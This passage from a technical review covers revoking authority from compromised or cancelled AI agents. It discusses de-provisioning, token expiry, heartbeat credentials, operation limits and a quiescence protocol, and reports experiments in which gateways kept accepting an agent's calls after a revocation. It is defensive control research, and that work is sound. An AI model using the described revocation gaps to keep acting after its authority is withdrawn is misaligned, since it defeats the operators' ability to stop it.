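If an attacker controls C, the operator should revoke every delegation to C, including B's, along with everything C has delegated. Liu and colleagues agree that revoking one delegation is the wrong response to a stolen key and that removing the whole agent is better.

Revoking C's credentials may not be enough. South warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other services, and that someone could use these later. The full response, called de-provisioning, is to delete the agent's identity at the identity provider, notify the connected organizations, and remove the agent from their access lists. This makes the revocation resilient, because no one can delegate to an identity that no longer exists.

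A global revocation removes the permission C gave D, but D may hold the same permission from an uncompromised agent. The path rule would then let D continue, although C may already have sent it harmful instructions. The operator should suspend D until someone has checked it. This is a precaution, because the LangGraph study did not test how often a compromised agent corrupts its subagents.

A may notice the attack before the operator does. APS lets A revoke only its own delegation, and Pidlisnyi leaves open whether anyone other than the issuer should be able to end a delegation. Any delegator should at least be able to suspend C for everyone while the operator investigates. Under the draft's optional suspension rules, a delegation can be paused for several reasons at once, and it stays paused until all of them are lifted.

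An attacker who controls A could use this power to suspend C and stop the shop's refunds without attacking B. The LangGraph results indicate the possible damage: removing the whole agent preserved none of the 320 shared agents that had another delegator. Suspensions should therefore be temporary and record the delegator responsible, and the operator should be able to lift them. With those limits, the shop loses some hours of work in a false alarm, while a real attack that continues through B may expose every customer's records.

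Other organizations may not cooperate with a revocation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three types of system: those governed by one organization, those in which several organizations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organization can act on every agent without the others' help only in the first type. If the translation company also delegates to C, the shop needs the company to agree in advance that it will also suspend C if C is reported compromised.

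### When a whole task tree must stop

Suppose a manager asks A and B to prepare a product recall together, then finds that the instructions were wrong. The manager wants all work on the recall to stop, including that of C and D, while ordinary deliveries and refunds continue. Within the recall, a delegation from one agent should not preserve another agent's authority, so the revocation is strong there and weak outside it. The revocation should also block new delegations under the recall's task identifier, or an agent that has not received the revocation message may restart part of the work.

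Calculating the effect of each revocation separately gives the wrong result here. Revoking the manager's delegation to A removes only A, because C still has a path through B, and revoking the delegation to B likewise removes only B. Combining these results leaves C and D running, although they have no remaining source of authority. Removing both delegations before searching for paths correctly revokes the authority of all four agents.

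The manager doesn't need to know that D exists. Under APS, any service that checks D's chain will find the revoked delegation at the top. If a descendant was offline during the revocation, Zhu and Wang's protocol stops it when it next tries to act, and lets it continue only with a new grant from an independent root. Pidlisnyi adds that a list of stopped agents is not proof that none are missing, because agents can delegate without telling anyone. A manager should therefore rely on the checks and use the list only for cleaning up.

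If several people share the task, any one of them should be able to stop it, and restarting should need whatever agreement the task originally required. One objection is that a single person could then destroy a week's joint work. This objection is strongest for large trees, where one command may stop hundreds of agents and the person giving it may not realize how many. Pidlisnyi describes a possible safeguard that would tie approval for a large revocation to an estimate of its effects and check the estimate again just before the revocation. Nobody has built or tested it, and waiting for approval could prolong any harm the agents are doing. Showing the manager the estimate without requiring approval would give a warning much like the one RESTRICT gives in SQL, but would not let anyone block the command.

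## When a revocation takes effect

VERA, from Liu and colleagues, determines which agents should lose authority by checking whether any valid path still leads to them from a root. That check does not determine when those agents can no longer use their authority. A revocation first changes a record, and the services that accept an agent's requests may keep using an older copy. Even when every service has the new record, work they accepted earlier may still finish.

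### Revocation during a transaction

System R already had such a delay in 1976. Its users worked in transactions, groups of one or more commands that the database treats as a unit. When a user first tried to use a table in a transaction, the system looked up the user's privileges in SYSAUTH and stored a summary in memory. It then checked only the summary, so a revocation after the first check had no effect until the transaction ended. Griffiths and Wade chose this design because users access tables constantly but seldom revoke privileges, so a full check before every action would take a lot of work and usually be unnecessary.

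In the eight-grant example, suppose G has already read table T in a long transaction when B revokes the privilege from D. The cascade deletes the grants to E and G, but G can keep reading T until the transaction ends. If E has not yet used T in its current transaction, E loses access at once. The summary covers all of a user's privileges on the table, so someone who has read a single row can keep inserting rows after losing the insert privilege. Griffiths and Wade set no maximum transaction length, so the delay has no fixed limit.

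### Revoking a token

AI agents usually prove their authority with tokens, and how soon a revocation takes effect depends on how a service checks them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two kinds of token. The first refers to a record at the authorization server, and the service must consult that server every time an agent presents the token. A revocation then takes effect at the next request, but every request needs an extra message, and the service cannot check these tokens if it loses contact with the server. The second kind is self-contained, so the service can check it without contacting the server. The service will keep accepting a revoked token of this kind until the token expires, unless the server can notify it some other way.

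An agent often has two tokens: an access token, which it shows to services, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. RFC 7009 treats them differently:

- If the server revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke all access tokens from the same authorization, provided it supports revoking access tokens. If it doesn't, the existing ones remain valid until they expire.
- If the server revokes an access token, it may also revoke the refresh token but does not have to. An agent that keeps its refresh token can simply obtain another access token.

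The server invalidates the token immediately, but Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the change may reach some servers later than others. The agent must stop using the token once it receives a success response, even though some services may still accept it.

The standard also requires the server to accept a revocation request only from the client that received the token, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. In the shop from the previous section, C could give up its own token this way, but A would need some other means to revoke C's token, such as an administrator's command at the authorization server.

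Expiry limits the delay without requiring a revocation message. If a token lasts an hour and the server revokes it just after issuing it, the holder can still use it for almost the whole hour. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay, but agents must then renew their tokens more often and will stop working sooner if they cannot reach the server.

### When a service has received the notice

The authorization server can also send notices to the services that keep copies of an agent's authority. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

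1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's server queues a signed notice.
3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway, the component that allows or refuses calls to a tool, starts refusing the agent and confirms this.
6. No forbidden effect occurs through any gateway during a set observation period.

They tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on 16 cloud machines, using the open-source identity server Keycloak. Two receivers each passed notices to four gateways. A network rule then blocked one receiver from reaching its gateways, although that receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice. Of 225 calls, 112 went to the blocked receiver's gateways, which accepted them all, and each of those calls changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second deployment.

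The figure of 112 does not estimate how often such failures happen, because the experiment cut off half the gateways by design. It shows that an operator who relies on the receiver's acknowledgement can declare a revocation complete while half the gateways have not applied it. Liu, Yu and Zhang also ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini that chose its own next steps. When the gateways had applied the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice had only reached the receivers, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which caused 145 changes.

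### Credentials that need a heartbeat

In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a revocation does not depend on delivering a notice. A parent agent regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its child agents. A child can use its credential only with a recent heartbeat:

1. The service sends the child a random number.
2. The child signs the number together with the latest heartbeat and returns them with its credential.
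3. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the credential belongs to that parent, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old.

The service needs only its own clock and the parent's public key, which it stored earlier. To revoke the children's authority, the operator stops the parent, and their last heartbeat soon becomes too old to use. The longest time for which a child can continue, W, has this limit:

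W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

Here W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of 10 and a clock difference of 1, the limit is 41 seconds. The limit includes the interval because a heartbeat carries the number of the interval in which the parent made it, not the exact time. The service accepts the heartbeat during that interval and the next three, a total of up to 40 seconds.

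Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds with these settings and calls the method a 90-fold improvement over OAuth. That comparison assumes tokens that last an hour. The improvement over five-minute credentials is about sevenfold.

The method still works if the service loses its network connection. But if the parent loses its connection, its children stop working too, because the service cannot tell a disconnected parent from a revoked one. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests with a maximum age of 30 seconds and 1.11% with a maximum age of 10 seconds, so faster revocation means more interruptions. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the rate to 0.01% at the 30-second setting.

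Deochake also stopped the root agent in a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents. The other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit for the test's settings. However, the published procedure checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat, so a coordinator that kept running could keep its workers authorized after the root had stopped. To prevent this, a service has to check a heartbeat for every level, and Deochake notes that the number of signatures to check grows with the hierarchy's depth.

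Someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep producing heartbeats until services receive a message to reject that key. To remove a single child, Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending it heartbeats, but every child receives the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could use a sibling's copy.

### A limit on the number of operations

A fast agent can perform many operations in 41 seconds, so *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting how many an agent can perform with a credential before it must ask for a new one.

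The idea comes from an analogy with computer memory. Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of data in a cache. When one core changes a value, the other copies are out of date until the hardware updates or invalidates them. Parakhin treats a token as a cached copy of a permission, and a revocation as a change to the original. In a common hardware scheme, each copy has one of four states, which Parakhin matches to the states of an agent's authority:

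| State of the cached copy | State of the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| Modified | The agent may delegate it |
| Exclusive | The agent is its only holder |
| Shared | Several agents hold it |
| Invalid | Revoked |

The analogy doesn't fit chains of delegation very well. Only one core at a time can have a modified copy, so Parakhin's model lets only one agent at a time hold a given capability in the state that allows delegation. In the eight-grant example, however, everyone can pass on the same privilege, so the example fits the model only if each grant counts as a separate capability.

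The more useful part compares four ways to limit the use of out-of-date permissions. With eager revocation, the authority notifies every holder and waits for confirmation. With periodic checks, agents ask the authority at set intervals whether their permission is still valid. The other two are expiry and the operation limit. The table gives the maximum number of operations each method should allow after a revocation, where *v* is the number of operations an agent performs per unit of time and *n* is the operation limit. It also gives the average number of unauthorized operations in two simulations.

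| Method | Limit for one credential | Three-level banking cascade | Single fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager revocation | *v* × network delay | 14.9 | 500 |
| Periodic checks | *v* × (network delay + check interval) | 35.3 | 2,400 |
| Expiry | *v* × lifetime | 29.9 | 6,000 |
| Operation limit | *n* | 32.3 | 50 |

The last limit caps the number of operations an agent can perform after revocation, regardless of its speed. If the agent has used *k* of its *n* operations when the authority revokes its permission, it has *n* − *k* left before it must ask for a new credential, which the authority refuses.

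In the banking simulation, an attacker has compromised a payment agent, and the revocation must travel down a chain of three delegations. Agents act in about half of the time steps. The network delay is 10 steps, the check interval is 40 steps and the credential lifetime is 120 steps. The operation limit is 60. The revocation comes at step 100, only 20 steps before the credentials expire, so expiry performs better than it would in the worst case.

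The timing also helps the operation limit, because each agent has used about 50 of its 60 operations by step 100. The totals are consistent with three affected agents. If the revocation had come just after they received new credentials, expiry and the operation limit would each have allowed about 180 operations, so the operation limit has no real advantage for agents this slow. It was also the least predictable method, with a standard deviation of 13.0 operations over ten runs, compared with 2.6 for expiry.

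The second simulation shows the benefit of limiting operations for fast agents. One agent performs 100 operations per step, and the authority revokes its credential at the start. A credential lifetime of 60 steps allows 6,000 further operations, while a limit of 50 operations allows only 50. These results match the formulas exactly because the simulator follows the same rules, so they don't show how real agents or networks would behave.

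Parakhin points out that the limit controls the number of operations but not the harm they do. An attacker with 50 operations left could use them to make the 50 largest payments. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so a group of agents can do more than any one of them. An idle agent might keep its unused operations for weeks, so a credential with an operation limit should also expire. A lower limit makes an agent contact the authority more often, since an agent with a limit of 50 must do so once every 50 operations.

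### Work that a service has already accepted

All these mechanisms can stop an agent from making new requests, but a service may already have accepted some of its work. Zhu and Wang address this problem for long-running agents. They want to establish that authority from one root can no longer cause any new protected effect, such as a payment or a booking, while work for other roots continues. They call this root-scoped quiescence.

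In their example of a message that stays in a queue after a credential is revoked, the worker also has authority from a second root. In the shop, the two roots could be the delivery manager and the refunds manager, who have both authorized the same remote worker. An agent working for the delivery manager reserves a van with a courier company and queues a message asking the worker to confirm the booking. The delivery manager then cancels the job. The controller receives a successful response to the cancellation and revokes the agent's token, but the worker can still confirm the booking.

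Removing all the worker's authority would also stop its work on refunds, but leaving that authority in place might let the worker complete the cancelled delivery on the refunds manager's authority. VERA's path rule can establish that the worker should keep some authority, but it does not cover the queued message.

### The cut and the barriers

Zhu and Wang's protocol begins with a *cut* in a permanent ledger. Each root's authority is divided into numbered periods, and the cut ends the current one. The same transaction fixes the lists of services the protocol must check and messages already travelling between them. After the cut, nobody can issue, delegate or enlarge authority from the old period, but the cut does not stop the worker from using authority it already has.

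Each service that can produce a protected effect must therefore install its own *barrier* after it learns of the cut. It places the barrier at the last point where it can still refuse, which for the courier company is just before it accepts the confirmation. The company then refuses any confirmation that relies on the delivery manager's old authority. If it accepted one before installing the barrier, the booking stands, but the company must issue a receipt showing that the acceptance came first. Only the order of events within the company matters, so the protocol never has to compare clocks at different services.

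A revocation therefore stops new delegations at the cut, but it stops effects at each service only at that service's barrier. Between the cut and the barrier, the worker may still confirm the van.

The protocol must also track messages between services. If the queue reports that it is empty just after sending a message, and the worker's service reports that it is empty just before receiving it, both reports are true but the work is still in transit. Zhu and Wang give every message a unique identifier. The protocol must show that each message was accepted, was refused or expired, and must account for any work that came from an accepted message.

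### Moving work to another root

For each piece of work, the protocol records the minimal sets of roots whose approval is enough, and old work can continue only while every root in at least one set still approves. If either manager's approval is enough, the sets are {delivery manager} and {refunds manager}. If the work needs both, the only set is {delivery manager, refunds manager}, and the work cannot continue once either withdraws.

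If an independent set exists, the system can move the work to it only by making a new authorization decision, confirming that the other root's authority is current, and changing the recorded support in a single step. The remaining operation must stay exactly the same and have no wider effects. In the shop, the worker's refunds already rely on the refunds manager and continue unchanged. The van booking could move to the refunds manager only if that manager's authority covered this booking, which it presumably does not.

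### Three possible verdicts

A separate verifier examines the evidence from all the services and reaches one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent*: every barrier is in place, and the protocol has accounted for all the old work and messages.
- *Not quiescent*: the evidence identifies something still active, such as an unfinished task or a message in transit.
- *Indeterminate*: the evidence is missing or contradictory, but nothing in it proves that old work is still active.

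Waiting longer never turns either of the last two verdicts into the first. If the courier company does not report whether it has installed a barrier, the verdict remains indeterminate. A quiescent verdict does not mean that the booking has been undone or that the worker is idle. If the company accepted the booking before it installed the barrier, someone has to cancel the booking separately.

### Seventeen tests of the design

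Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, and all of them had the expected outcome.

| Test | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late effect went through |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | The late effect went through; not quiescent |
| Cut and barrier | 2 | The system refused the late effect; quiescent |
| Cut and barrier, followed by a restart or a request from an out-of-date process | 2 | The system refused the late effect; quiescent |
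| Work moved to an independent root | 1 | The work continued; quiescent |
| Two effects accepted before the barrier, with receipts | 1 | Quiescent |
| Unfinished work or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| A service or barrier that supplied no evidence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Conflicting requests, incomplete authority, and unknown or reopened messages | 4 | The system rejected the invalid steps |

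The first three rows are the most informative because the system had scheduled the same kind of effect before each intervention, and only the barrier stopped it. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes and rejected 44 altered records.

These are tests of the design, not of deployed systems. The ledger was a local file, the worker was a process on the same machine, the effects were harmless records, and no outside service took part. A real courier company would have to provide a barrier and reliable receipts. Cancellation in MCP and A2A guarantees neither, because under those protocols a service is only expected to try to stop a task.

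The protocol also has no time limit, so if the courier company is offline for a week, the manager may have to wait a week for a definite answer. Heartbeats, by contrast, cut off an agent's new requests within seconds, but they don't stop a booking if the courier company no longer checks the agent's credential before completing it. A system can use both. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that a credential no longer works, provided the clocks are reliable, but they still require the service to account for everything it accepted before the credential expired.
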